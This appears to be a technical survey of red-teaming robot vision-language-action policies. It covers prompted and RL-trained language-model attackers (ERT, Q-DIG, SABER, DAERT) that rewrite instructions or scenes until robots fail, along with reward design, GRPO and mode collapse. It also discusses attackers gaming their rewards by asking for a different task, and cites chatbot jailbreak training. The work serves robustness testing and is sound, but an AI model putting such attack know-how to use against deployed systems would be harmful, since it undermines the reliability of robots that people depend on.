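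A penalty subtracts an amount from the reward for each invalid attack. If changing the task earns 1 and the penalty is 0.3, the attacker keeps 0.7, which is more than the average of 0.4 it would earn from a valid rewording that works 40% of the time. Only a penalty of at least 1 guarantees that no invalid attack earns a net reward.

A constraint limits the share of invalid attacks to, say, 2%. The training program raises the penalty while the share is above the limit and lowers it while the share is below. The designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty, but the limit holds only on average, and even 2% can account for many of the failures found. If every invalid attack makes the robot fail and only 5% of valid ones do, 29% of the failures will come from invalid attacks.

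Rewriting programs do not always drift from the original task. In an automatic audit, *VLA Grounder* (2026) found that only 1.11% of its rewritten instructions changed the intended object or target, even though its guidance to preserve meaning was not a hard constraint. But that program rewrites instructions to help the robot succeed, so changing the task would usually lower its reward. An attacker is rewarded when the robot fails, so changing the task could raise its reward, and a similar audit could find many more such changes.

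Zhao and colleagues use the solver to repair each scene, then subtract the squared size of the correction from the scene's score. The search therefore learns to propose scenes that need little repair. If the program measures positions in metres, however, moving a plate by 30 centimetres lowers the score by only 0.09, which is small compared with a failure rate of 0.75.

### When a rewording adds requirements

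A meaning check for instructions often uses a language model to score how similar two sentences are, with a threshold for acceptance. If a robot is told to put the milk in the basket, an attacker might rewrite the instruction as "Turn the milk carton upright, then lower it gently into the basket without disturbing anything else." The two sentences will probably score as similar because the object and destination are the same, but the new one also specifies how the carton should be turned and how carefully the robot should move.

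Any robot that does everything in the longer instruction will also put the milk in the basket, which is all that the success predicate checks, so a competent robot should still pass. If the target policy drops the carton, that is a real failure, but it is poor evidence that the robot is sensitive to wording, because the extra work of turning the carton may have caused the drop. A careful robot could also run out of time, since the benchmark's time limit is meant for the simpler task.

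Such additions are common in this literature. In Karnik and colleagues' experiments, the robot failed at the drawer task when told to grip the handle "gently". Srikanth and colleagues define eight styles of attack, including one that adds adverbs such as "carefully" and another that adds details about how to carry out the task. People say such things to robots, so these additions are worth testing, but a tester should count them separately from plain synonyms.

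A better check would test whether every rollout that satisfies the new instruction also satisfies the original, and whether the reverse is true. If both are true, the new instruction is a rewording. If only the first is true, the attacker has made the task harder, as with the milk carton. If the first is false, the robot could obey the new instruction and still fail the original task, so the attack is invalid. A similarity score can't separate these cases because it is the same, or nearly the same, in both directions.

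### Scenes that no robot could handle

An attacker can also keep the instruction intact and put the plate out of the robot's reach. A reward based only on failure is highest for such a scene, so Srikanth et al. and Zhao et al. both give zero reward for inputs on which the robot always fails.

Srikanth and colleagues score each instruction by p(1 − p), where p is the robot's failure rate. This is the variance of a pass-or-fail result, and it is highest when the robot fails half the time. They chose it to find instructions at the edge of the robot's ability and to discourage extreme ones that no longer describe the task. Zhao and colleagues use the measured failure rate as the score but change it to zero if every rollout fails. Because they run only four rollouts per scene, a scene the robot can sometimes handle may score zero by chance, which would not happen if the true failure rate were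 known.

| True failure rate p | Bare failure reward | Srikanth and colleagues: p(1 − p) | Zhao and colleagues, if p were known | Zhao and colleagues, average score from four rollouts | Chance that all four rollouts fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 66% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

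If the robot's true failure rate in a scene is 0.9, it fails all four rollouts with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and the rule then discards the scene even though the robot can sometimes handle it. For a true failure rate p, the average score from four rollouts is p − p⁴, which peaks at p ≈ 0.63. The rule therefore favours scenes where the robot fails somewhat more than half the time, and a 90% failure rate scores about the same as a 25% one. Ten rollouts per scene would cut the chance of discarding the 90% scene to 35%, but the attacker could then try fewer than half as many scenes.

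The variance score is less sensitive to the number of rollouts. Using few rollouts shrinks the average score by the same proportion for every failure rate p, so the inputs keep the same order when ranked by average score. But even with unlimited rollouts, an instruction that fails 90% of the time gets the same score as one that fails 10% of the time.

Both rules treat certain failure as a sign that something is wrong with the input, but often the robot is just bad at the task. One genuine success proves that a scene is solvable, but no number of failures by the same robot can prove that it isn't. In a side experiment, Zhao and colleagues drew about 800 scenes per robot evenly from the whole permitted range and counted those that produced both successes and failures. π0-FAST, a variant of π0, had none because it failed consistently, while the stronger π0.5 had 179 on average. Since both robots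 faced scenes from the same range, many of the scenes where π0-FAST always failed were almost certainly solvable.

Whether this loss is acceptable depends on what the tester wants the failures for. Zhao and colleagues retrain the robot on its own successes, so a scene without any is useless to them. Srikanth and colleagues retrain it on existing demonstrations paired with the new instructions, so they could still use an instruction that always fails. For someone deciding whether a robot is safe to sell, an ordinary instruction that fails every time is the most important thing the search could find. Listing cases that always fail separately and checking them would be better than scoring them as zero. The check is fairly easy for attacks on wording because the scene has not changed. A successful run with the original instruction shows that the task is possible, so only the meaning of the new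 instruction remains in doubt.

For scenes, a second robot can check whether the task is possible. PAIRED, a method for generating training environments that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds this check into the reward. One program designs an environment, two learners attempt it, and the designer's reward is the second learner's score minus the first's. This difference estimates regret, which is how much worse the first learner did than it could have done. For a frozen robot, the reward would be the target policy's failure rate minus the second robot's. If the plate is out of reach, both robots fail every time and the reward is zero. If the target always fails and the second robot always succeeds, the scene gets the full reward of 1.

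Regret needs twice as many rollouts, and the difference between two noisy estimates is noisier than either. With four rollouts per robot and true failure rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is 35 percentage points. The choice of second robot matters even more. Two VLAs trained on similar data may fail in the same scenes, and regret would then be low despite their shared weakness. A motion planner that reads object positions directly from the simulator would be a more independent reference for what the arm can physically do, though a tester would have to write its goal in code.

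### Getting different attacks

Even an attacker that finds only valid, solvable attacks may find the same one over and over. *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mode collapse to the way reinforcement learning maximises reward, and *DiveR-CT* (2024) describes it in attacks on chatbots. Under GRPO, a rewording that makes the robot fail every time becomes more likely with each round of training. Eventually the whole group consists of near-copies that all receive the same reward of 1, so the attacker stops learning.

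The simplest remedy is a bonus for novelty. The reward becomes 1 for a failure plus β times a novelty score, which might be a language model's measure of how far the new instruction is from earlier ones. With β = 0.5 and novelty between 0 and 1, a completely new instruction that makes the robot fail gets 1.5, and an old one that does so gets 1. But a completely new instruction that does no harm still gets 0.5, so if the robot rarely fails, the easiest way to earn reward is to produce new but harmless instructions. Giving the bonus only when the robot fails prevents this, but then there is no reward to learn from until the first failure.

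A novelty bonus also depends on how it measures difference. A search that maximises the distance between sentences will produce varied sentences, but not necessarily varied failures. Two sentences with no words in common may make the arm miss the plate for the same reason, while two that differ by one word may expose separate faults.

Tong and colleagues avoid a separate bonus by evaluating a uniform policy, which chooses each option with equal probability. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses the same idea for mathematical problems. Suppose an attacker writes its instruction word by word. If it starts with "lower", 30% of random continuations make the robot fail, and if it starts with "place", 20% do. The best continuation after either word is certain to make the robot fail, so an attacker that considers only that continuation rates the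 two words equally and may end up always using one of them. An attacker that chooses in line with the percentages will favour "lower" but keep using "place".

The theory behind this assumes that the same choices always lead to the same result, with a pass-or-fail reward at the end. These assumptions suit mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but they fit a robot controlled by a model such as π0 less well because its movements are partly random.

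A tester can also keep an archive of varied attacks instead of adding variety to the reward. The tester divides possible attacks into categories and keeps the best attack in each. Srikanth and colleagues use one category for each of their eight styles. A language model decides which style a new instruction belongs to, and the instruction enters the archive if that category is empty or if it has a higher p(1 − p) than the current entry. A second attack that relies on adverbs therefore adds nothing to the archive unless it scores higher than the first. The archive also preserves the variety found earlier if the search later becomes repetitive.

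However, someone has to choose the categories in advance. With eight styles, the archive holds at most eight instructions per task. If a robot confuses left and right, that weakness has no category of its own. An instruction that exposes it might be filed under slang, for example, and kept only if it scores higher than the best slang attack.

Zhao and colleagues avoid naming categories by using the robot model's internal activity. At the start of each rollout, they record the activations just before the layer that produces movements and compress them to two numbers, which place the scene in a cell of a 100-by-100 grid. The search tries to maximise the sum of each occupied cell's highest failure rate, so similar scenes in one cell count only once.

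Rewarding only a new record in a cell would make rewards sparse again, since four rollouts give few possible scores and many ties. Zhao and colleagues therefore give each cell a threshold t, which starts at zero, and set the reward to the scene's score minus t, minus any penalty for repairs. After each scene, if the score is higher than t, t moves a tenth of the way towards it. Suppose ten scenes in a row land in the same cell, each with a score of 0.75. The reward falls from 0.75 for the first to 0.29 for the tenth, which is little more than a scene with a failure rate of 0.25 would get in an empty cell. This gives the attacker a growing incentive to move to other cells, without anyone having to set the weight of a novelty bonus.

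This grid requires access to the model's internal activations, so the method is no longer a black-box attack. The two numbers keep only about half the variation in those activations. With a budget of 3,200 rollouts, the search can try 800 scenes and fill at most 8% of the 10,000 cells, so a slight change to an old scene may be enough to reach an empty cell and earn full reward again. Even so, the scenes were more varied, by a separate image-based measure, than those from a search for failure alone. On π0.5, the hardest of the three robots to defeat, the search with the archive also found more scenes that the robot sometimes failed and sometimes solved.

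## Searching for failing instructions with a prompted model

The simplest way to use simulated failures is to put them in a prompt. A language model writes instructions, the robot tries them in simulation, and the next prompt lists the instructions that made the robot fail. The model's weights never change. Instead, the model improves through in-context learning, the tendency of large language models to imitate examples in their prompt, so it loses the improvement when the tester clears the prompt.

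### Embodied Red Teaming

Karnik and colleagues introduced this approach in November 2024 as Embodied Red Teaming (ERT). Their attacker is GPT-4o, which accepts images as well as text. For each task, the program runs the following loop:

1. It gives GPT-4o a picture of the scene, a bare task name such as "turn_off_light" and any examples collected so far. The prompt asks for instructions that describe the task correctly, resemble what a person might say and still challenge the robot.
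2. GPT-4o writes five sets of instructions, with ten in each set for CALVIN.
3. CLIP, a model that turns text into lists of numbers, measures how much the instructions in each set differ, and the program keeps the most varied set.
4. The robot tries every instruction in that set.
5. The program adds the instructions that made the robot fail to the prompt and starts again.

Writing instructions takes much less compute than running rollouts, so the program can discard forty of every fifty untested. The paper's formula for variety averages similarity, so maximising it as printed would select the most repetitive set, but the text makes clear that the intention is to select a varied one.

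The main target was 3D-Diffuser, a policy with about 200 million parameters. Its success rate fell from about 90% with CALVIN's original instructions to 53% with ERT's, and from 79% to 3% on RLBench. OpenVLA's success rate at picking up a Coke can in SimplerEnv fell from 76% to 31%. These rates are averages over every instruction in each set, not just the ones that failed.

Much of the drop on CALVIN didn't require a search. In a baseline called Rephrase, GPT-4o rewrites the benchmark's own instructions without seeing a picture or getting any feedback. This cut 3D-Diffuser's success to 67%, a drop of about 23 points, compared with 37 for ERT. Karnik and colleagues suspect that seeing the original wording keeps GPT-4o's rewrites close to the robot's training data. ERT never shows GPT-4o that wording, and even the instructions from its first round were harder for the robot than Rephrase's.

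The RLBench and OpenVLA results also came from a first round, before GPT-4o's prompt included any failures. Only the CALVIN results therefore involved feedback, and there later rounds lowered success further. That drop may not depend on the earlier instructions being failures, because any earlier instructions in the prompt might push GPT-4o towards stranger wording. Filling the prompt with randomly chosen earlier instructions would test this.

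### Why success fell furthest on RLBench

Karnik and colleagues attribute the collapse on RLBench to the instructions in its training data. RLBench has only a few instructions per task, all generated from templates, whereas people wrote the instructions in CALVIN. A policy trained on only a few fixed sentences can treat each one as a label for a task without learning what the individual words mean, in which case a new sentence matches no label.

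This is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, and some of ERT's instructions for RLBench left out information. One original instruction was to put a lid on "the white jar", while ERT's version mentioned only "the jar lid". If there were two jars on the table, ERT's version wouldn't specify which one to close. But guessing between two jars would still succeed about half the time, so such missing details can hardly explain a fall to 3%.

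Later evidence supports the idea that robots memorise phrases. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) tested π0.5 on pairs of instructions that differed by a single edit. On tasks from the model's fine-tuning data, 44% of the pairs produced significantly different success rates, compared with 5% on other tasks, which is about the rate expected by chance at their threshold. They estimate that training π0 on reworded instructions improved its success on naturally phrased requests by 20% in relative terms, but one edit could still change its success rate by up to 61 percentage points.

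Karnik and colleagues also gave the CALVIN instructions to GR-1, a policy trained on a large collection of videos. Its success fell significantly too, although ERT had used only 3D-Diffuser's failures to refine the instructions. They take this as a sign that the two policies share a weakness. But an instruction that asks for the wrong task will make every robot fail, so they needed to check that the instructions were valid.

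### Instructions that ask for something else

ERT relies on the prompt to keep GPT-4o's instructions relevant to the task, which doesn't always work. For the CALVIN task of pushing an object into a drawer, the instruction with the lowest success rate, 7%, was "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully." A robot that followed this instruction exactly would never push the object in. The paper discusses it as an example of a drawer-opening instruction, which it would suit, but the results list it under the pushing task.

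Another instruction for the drawer task refers to a yellow ball, although CALVIN's movable objects are red, blue and pink blocks. A switch turns on the lightbulb in CALVIN, but six of the first ten instructions for that task involve plugging the bulb in, tightening or securing it in its socket, or looking for a pull chain or remote control. GPT-4o also sometimes split the steps of one task across several instructions. One instruction for rotating a block only asks the robot to locate the block with its camera.

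Feedback can make invalid instructions more common. The robot nearly always fails on an invalid instruction, so the program adds it to the next prompt as a good example, and GPT-4o writes more like it. The reported success rates don't separate these failures from failures on valid instructions.

Some of the real failures, however, are striking. "Spin the pink item to face right" worked 3% of the time and "Switch on the light-emitting diode" 17%. Lifting tasks were much more reliable, and even the worst instruction for lifting the blue block off the table worked 95% of the time. The list of OpenVLA's failures is less reliable, because the robot seems to have tried each instruction only once, and it failed about a quarter of the time even with the original wording. This may be partly why Karnik and colleagues saw no clear pattern in those failures.

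### Keeping the best attack of each style

ERT doesn't ensure that it tries different kinds of wording. Quality-diversity search does this by keeping an archive of the best attack in each category. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced the basic version, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and some features, such as its height and weight. The features define a grid, and each cell holds the fastest design found so far for one combination of height and weight. The program repeatedly picks a stored design at random, changes it slightly, and measures the new design's speed and features. The new design goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a slower design.

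This can also find better solutions than searching for a single best design, because a mediocre design in one cell may be a small change away from an excellent one in another. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) saw this effect in *Rainbow Teaming*, which used an archive to attack chatbots. A language model rewrote stored prompts to fit new categories, and the attacks worked less well when the model started from scratch or stayed within one category.

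In March 2026, Srikanth and colleagues adapted this method to robots and called it Q-DIG. It divides its archive into the eight styles listed in the table below. The examples illustrate the styles for the bowl task and are not instructions from the paper.

| Style | How "put the bowl on the plate" might change |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | "Reach for the bowl, grip it, lift it, move it over the plate and let go" |
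| Uncommon vocabulary | "Deposit the vessel upon the plate" |
| Tone suited to a human | "Use your hands to put the bowl on the plate" |
| Adverbs | "Carefully put the bowl on the plate" |
| Unnecessary detail about how to act | "Hold the bowl by its rim and put it on the plate" |
| Wordy phrasing | "See to it that the bowl comes to be on the plate" |
| Casual speech | "Just stick that bowl on the plate" |
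| References to other senses | "Put the bowl on the plate so that it clinks" |

The search starts from the original instruction. In each round, the program picks an instruction from its archive and gives it to GPT-4o with a picture of the scene and a target style. GPT-4o writes five sets of ten rewrites, and the program keeps the most varied set. The robot then runs each instruction in that set several times. GPT-4o also judges which style each instruction belongs to, and for each style the program archives the instruction whose failure rate is closest to half.

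Samvelyan and colleagues avoided using a classifier to sort their prompts because it can make mistakes. They instead filed each prompt under the category they had asked for, although the rewrite may not match the request. Another problem with using a classifier is that it has to choose one style when an instruction fits several. For example, Srikanth and colleagues' project page lists an instruction Q-DIG found for pushing a Coke can, "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container", which has both an adverb and uncommon words.

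The judge assigns a style but doesn't check whether the instruction still asks for the original task. The score excludes instructions that always fail, which removes many invalid ones, but some could still get through. Suppose the original task is to put the bowl on the plate, and GPT-4o writes "put the bowl beside the plate". If the robot follows that instruction half the time and otherwise defaults to putting the bowl on the plate, the original test counts half of its attempts as failures, so this invalid instruction gets the highest possible score.

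### Variety, naturalness and difficulty

On LIBERO, Srikanth and colleagues report that Q-DIG's instructions covered an average of 97% of the eight styles, compared with 33% for ERT and 36% for Rephrase. But Q-DIG aims for these styles and the other methods don't, and the same kind of judge that sorts its instructions by style also measures coverage. The result shows that GPT-4o can write in a requested style and recognise it afterwards, not that Q-DIG found more kinds of weakness in the robot. Five of the eight styles come from Karnik and colleagues' analysis of ERT's own failures, so ERT can produce those five across a whole benchmark, though perhaps not for every task.

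Q-DIG's advantage is smaller on measures of diversity that don't use the eight styles. Its instructions differed more from one another in meaning than those of the other two methods, according to a language model's sentence embeddings. The three methods were about equal in the overlap of words and phrases, though Rephrase was slightly the most varied on LIBERO.

Srikanth and colleagues also asked 40 people how human the instructions sounded. For each of five tasks, participants saw pictures of the start and the goal and ranked one instruction from each method. Q-DIG had the best average rank, at 1.67, followed by Rephrase at 2.10 and ERT at 2.24. On a seven-point scale, participants rated Q-DIG's instructions 1.07 points higher than ERT's, but not significantly higher than Rephrase's.

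I would give this study limited weight as evidence of what people say to robots. If everyone saw the same instructions, the comparison uses only fifteen sentences. The statistical test for the rankings also assumes independent samples, but each person ranked all three methods. Participants wrote their own instructions before the ranking, and including those would have shown how close Q-DIG comes to real speech.

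Srikanth and colleagues compared the difficulty of the instructions by testing two per task from each method, with 50 rollouts each. The table shows success rates on LIBERO-Goal before any retraining.

| Instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 97% | 77% |
| Rephrase | 90% | 91% | 28% |
| ERT | 66% | 62% | 18% |
| Q-DIG | 64% | 68% | 34% |

ERT's instructions were harder than Q-DIG's for two of the three robots, as expected, since Q-DIG's score discourages instructions that make the robot fail every time. Plain rephrasing alone cut GR00T N1.6's success rate by more than half, so a tester could find many failures without a search.

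### The cost of each round

Rollouts take so much compute that Srikanth and colleagues ran only three rounds per task on SimplerEnv and six on LIBERO, or twelve for π0.5, which was harder to defeat. The scores in an archive they show for one LIBERO task are consistent with ten rollouts per instruction. At that rate, six rounds of ten instructions would need 600 rollouts per task, or 6,000 for the whole suite.

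Samvelyan and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds against chatbots, testing one new prompt per round for an archive of 100 cells, which is 20 attempts per cell. Six rounds of Q-DIG give seven or eight attempts per cell, so the gap in attempts per cell is smaller than the gap in rounds. Having only six rounds limits successive improvements more, because an instruction can be rewritten at most six times before the search ends.

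A test that needs no simulation could screen instructions before the simulator runs them. Watts and Cui compare the gripper commands that π0 predicts under a new wording with the commands in a recorded demonstration of the same task. Within a task, this comparison had a correlation of 0.54 with success in the simulator, which is strong enough to discard some instructions early but too weak to replace rollouts.

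Testers also have to choose tasks where the wording matters, which is why Srikanth and colleagues used only LIBERO-Goal. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction to π0 with a generic command such as "do something". π0 still succeeded 29% to 43% of the time on three other LIBERO suites, but only 2% of the time on LIBERO-Goal.

### Searching for wordings that work

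Watts and Cui ran a similar search for the wording most likely to make a robot succeed, rather than fail. A vision-language model writes 16 versions of an instruction in each of three rounds, and each new prompt includes every earlier version with its score. ERT's prompt contains only failures, so GPT-4o can't compare them with wordings that worked.

They also checked whether the improvement was due to luck. For π0, they chose the best wording after 36 rollouts per version, then tested it again, including on six layouts not used to choose it. The improvement was just as large on those layouts. A search for failures would benefit from the same check.

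With the original instructions, π0 did 21 percentage points worse on tasks that mentioned unfamiliar objects than on tasks whose nouns were all in its training data. With the best wording for each task, the gap shrank to three points. So when a robot fails with an unfamiliar object, it may be able to handle the object but not understand the word for it.

Success could depend heavily on wording. In LIBERO, π0.5 succeeded every time with "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". Watts and Cui had a language model turn 5,453 scored wordings into ten to twenty rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". Rewriting instructions by these rules raised π0's success on twelve new tasks by a relative 16% to 27%, so at least some of the failures follow a pattern. Other effects were specific to a task. Calling the eggplant "purple" raised success by 61 points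 on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

### When a prompted search is worth using

A prompted search needs no training, works with any robot that a tester can run, and produces sentences that a person can read and check. A fixed list of rewordings has most of the same advantages and needs no search. LIBERO-Para is such a list for LIBERO-Goal. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), it changes how an instruction describes the action or the object and leaves the scene and the success test unchanged. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports that models with 97% to 99% success on the original instructions fall to between 46% and 76% on this list. ERT and Q-DIG brought the success of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 down to between 62% and 68%. The models differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give no sign that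 the searches find harder instructions than a good list. The advantage of a search is that it can adapt to a particular robot or a new task.

Q-DIG can only organise its search around weaknesses that someone has already named. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible way round this for chatbots by grouping similar prompts as the search proceeds, without a preset grid. A robot version could group instructions by what the arm did wrong. A developer would learn more from those groups than from groups based on sentence style.

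Training an attacker's weights can produce more failures than prompting alone. Tong and colleagues trained an attacker that cut the average success rate of π0 and OpenVLA from 93% to 6%. Wu and colleagues' trained attacker also needed 55% fewer character edits than prompted GPT models. For a tester who can run only a few hundred rollouts per task, I would still start with a fixed list and then use a prompted search, checking by hand that each failing instruction asks for the right task.

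## Training a language model to write failing instructions

A prompted attacker has to start again for every new task, but a trained one keeps what it has learned in its weights, so it can write attacks for tasks it has never seen. Two projects from the spring of 2026 trained attackers to write instructions that make robots fail. SABER, by Wu and colleagues, makes small edits to an instruction, while DAERT, by Tong and colleagues, can rewrite the whole sentence. In their headline results, SABER cut robots' success rate from 94% to 73%, and DAERT cut it from 93% to 6%. Much of that gap probably comes from what each attacker was allowed to do.

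### From failed rollouts to new weights

SABER learns by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training a language model in mathematics. As in the simpler version described earlier, the robot tries each altered instruction in a group once, and the attacker compares each reward with the group's average. GRPO also divides the difference by the spread of the rewards, which turns the reward r_i of each version into an advantage,

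A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

In the earlier example, two of the eight versions made the robot fail and received a reward of 1, and the other six received 0, so μ = 0.25 and σ = √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The two that caused failures each get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and the other six each get −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

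The attacker writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to a set of probabilities. Training raises the probability of every token in a version with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in a version with a negative advantage, in proportion to the advantage. The reward doesn't show which word caused the failure, so training adjusts unrelated words by the same rule. Over many groups, those unrelated words appear about equally often in failing and harmless versions, so the increases and decreases in their probabilities roughly cancel.

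Clipping and a KL penalty limit how far one lucky group can move the attacker. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once it has grown by a set proportion, often 20%. For a token that started at 10%, the incentive disappears above 12% until the next set of rollouts. The KL penalty penalizes the attacker for drifting away from the language model it started as.

The number of failures in a group determines how much the attacker learns from it:

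| Versions out of eight that make the robot fail | Advantage of each failing version | Advantage of each harmless version | Relative size of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column is σ. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with pass-or-fail rewards, the update to the attacker equals σ times the difference between the average gradient of the failing versions and that of the harmless ones. The update is therefore largest when the group is evenly split and zero when it is unanimous, as in the first and last rows.

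Unanimous groups are common. If each version has a probability p of making the robot fail, a group of eight is unanimous with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is 10% when p is 0.25 and 66% when p is 0.05. Bay and Yearick calculate that when p is 0.05, a group needs 69 attempts to produce 95% of the update a very large group would give. When p is 0.5, it needs 11.

*DAPO* (2025), on training language models to reason, discards groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. This is much less attractive when each rollout requires simulating a robot. If the robot fails 5% of the time, the attacker would need about three groups, or 24 rollouts, to get one group it could learn from. Picking tasks on which the attacker already succeeds some of the time would waste less simulation.

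With only one rollout per version, the reward also depends partly on luck. If a robot fails 10% of the time regardless of wording, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one failure, and a harmless version will then get a large advantage by chance. These errors aren't biased towards any wording, so they tend to cancel over many groups, but they slow training.

### How SABER trains its attacker

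SABER's attacker is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues keep its original weights fixed and train a small set of added weights, about 75 megabytes. They train three separate attackers: one to make the robot fail, one to make it take more steps, and one to make it commit more violations, such as collisions.

The attacker edits the instruction with two tools. One shows it the places it could edit, and the other makes the edit it chooses. It can introduce typos, such as "plck" for "pick", replace, remove or add words, or insert a clause, such as an extra constraint or an expression of uncertainty. It can use up to four rounds of tool use and 200 character edits, and is penalized for using them.

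Training has two stages. First, the small model learns to imitate example attacks that GPT-5 mini, a larger commercial model, produces with the same tools. It is then trained with GRPO on the first seven tasks in each of LIBERO's four suites, with π0.5 as the target policy. The failure attacker that Wu and colleagues released, described in IntelligenceLab's *SABER Attack Agent*, comes from step 150 of the second stage.

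During training, the attackers moved from inserting broad clauses to changing selected words, while typos contributed little. By the end, the attacker trained to make the robot fail changed an average of 13 characters per instruction, compared with 122 for the one trained to waste the robot's time.

### SABER's results on new tasks

Wu and colleagues tested the attackers on the three remaining tasks in each suite, against π0.5 and five policies they had not trained against. The table shows averages over all six policies. For each of the three measures, it reports results for the attacker trained for that measure.

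| Suite | Success, clean | Success, attacked | Drop in points | Steps, relative to clean | Violations, relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6% | 86.7% | 8.9 | 1.95 | 1.06 |
| Object | 97.8% | 88.9% | 8.9 | 1.44 | 0.99 |
| Goal | 100% | 51.1% | 48.9 | 2.56 | 2.59 |
| Long | 82.2% | 66.7% | 15.5 | 1.15 | 1.39 |
| All | 93.9% | 73.3% | 20.6 | 1.55 | 1.33 |

Each policy attempted each task five times, so its result on a suite is based on 15 rollouts, and one rollout changes the success rate by 6.7 percentage points. π0.5's drop on Spatial was a single rollout. The Goal result is much more reliable, because the six policies together went from 90 successes in 90 rollouts to 46. But those rollouts cover only three tasks. A policy that goes from 15 successes to 8 may have failed every attempt at one task and some attempts at another, so results on the other seven Goal tasks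 could be quite different.

Wu and colleagues say the suites differ because Goal and Long demand more planning. A simpler explanation is that the robot needs the words in Goal but can usually rely on the picture in Spatial and Object, which was the reason given earlier for using Goal to test wording. This difference would also have affected training. If π0.5 fails 2% of the time on the Object tasks whatever the wording, 85% of groups of eight contain no failure, and the failures in the rest are due to chance. The attacker may have learned most of what it learned from the Goal tasks.

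Some of the 55% increase in steps probably reflects ordinary task failure, because a robot that misses the bowl usually keeps trying until the time limit. The violation attacker had no effect on average in the Object suite, and for InternVLA-M1 in the Spatial suite, violations fell from 476 per rollout to 130. Wu and colleagues suggest that altered instructions can sometimes lead to safer behaviour, though a robot that barely touches anything would also have few violations.

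### What the training added

To test whether training helped, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the same tools without training it. GPT-5 mini cut success by 14.5 points, and SABER cut it by 16.7. Steps rose by 37% with GPT-5 mini and 38% with SABER, and violations rose by 25% and 27%. SABER's three figures are identical to its results against π0.5, so the comparison seems to use only that policy, which SABER had trained against. With 60 rollouts, SABER's 2.2-point lead in cutting success is little more than one rollout, and the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. SABER's clearer advantage is that it needed fewer than half as many character edits.

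It is also unclear how much of SABER's skill came from simulated failures. GPT-5 mini wrote the warm-up examples, so the small model began by copying the attacker it later narrowly beat. Wu and colleagues report results for GRPO alone and for the warm-up followed by GRPO, but not for the warm-up alone, so readers can't tell how much GRPO added after the warm-up.

They report that the warm-up matters, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for how much. The text puts the loss from skipping it at 5.8%, while the table figures given earlier imply 8.0 points. If this test also used 60 rollouts, neither figure is much larger than chance could produce.

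### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

The way training updates the attacker helps explain the mode collapse described earlier. Suppose an attacker uses wording A 60% of the time, wording B 30% and wording C 10%. A and B always make the robot fail and earn a reward of 1, while C never does and earns 0. The average reward is 0.9, so A and B each beat it by 0.1. But A appears twice as often as B, so training reinforces it twice as often, and its lead over B grows even though the two are equally good. Once C has disappeared, every reward equals the average, so training stops and B doesn't regain its share.

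If A works slightly more often than B, using A every time earns the most reward. GRPO also discourages experiments once an attacker is successful. As the first table shows, when seven versions out of eight work, the one that doesn't gets an advantage of −2.65, and it may well be the only one that contained something new.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this narrowing in attacks on chatbots. Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker with GRPO, rewarding it only for success, while also training the chatbot to resist it. At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava measured how much the eight differed in meaning and compared this with the attacker's variety before training. In three runs, the attacker lost 37% to 39% of its variety while its success against the original chatbot rose by 58 to 81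 percentage points.

The narrowing came late. In two of the runs, variety first increased, in one case to 1.66 times its starting level, and did not fall clearly and persistently below three-quarters of the starting level until after 20 to 22 of the 24 updates. The attacker did not have to succeed every time before it began repeating itself. Near the end, about 40% of its training attacks worked, and 89% of its groups still contained both successes and failures, up from 39% at the start. Someone watching only the reward and the share of useful groups would have thought that training was going well.

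A robot attacker may stop training before this stage because rollouts are slow. Each of Tava's runs used 36,864 attacks. At a minute per simulated rollout, that many would take one simulator almost 26 days. On the other hand, a robot policy that is frozen never learns to resist, so training puts less pressure on the attacker to abandon an attack that works.

Some trained attackers seem to avoid the problem. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a text attacker that trained against many models and kept producing highly varied attacks, even across repeated attempts in the same training environment. People judged this variety by reading the attacks, and Tava's results suggest that measuring it over the whole of training would be more convincing.

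### How DAERT keeps more attacks alive

As described earlier, Tong and colleagues try to prevent this collapse with a uniform policy, which values each word by how often random continuations make the robot fail. For a partial sentence s and a possible next word a, the value is

Q(s, a) = the average of Q(s′, a′) over every possible following word a′,

where s′ is the sentence after adding a. At the end of the sentence, Q is simply the reward.

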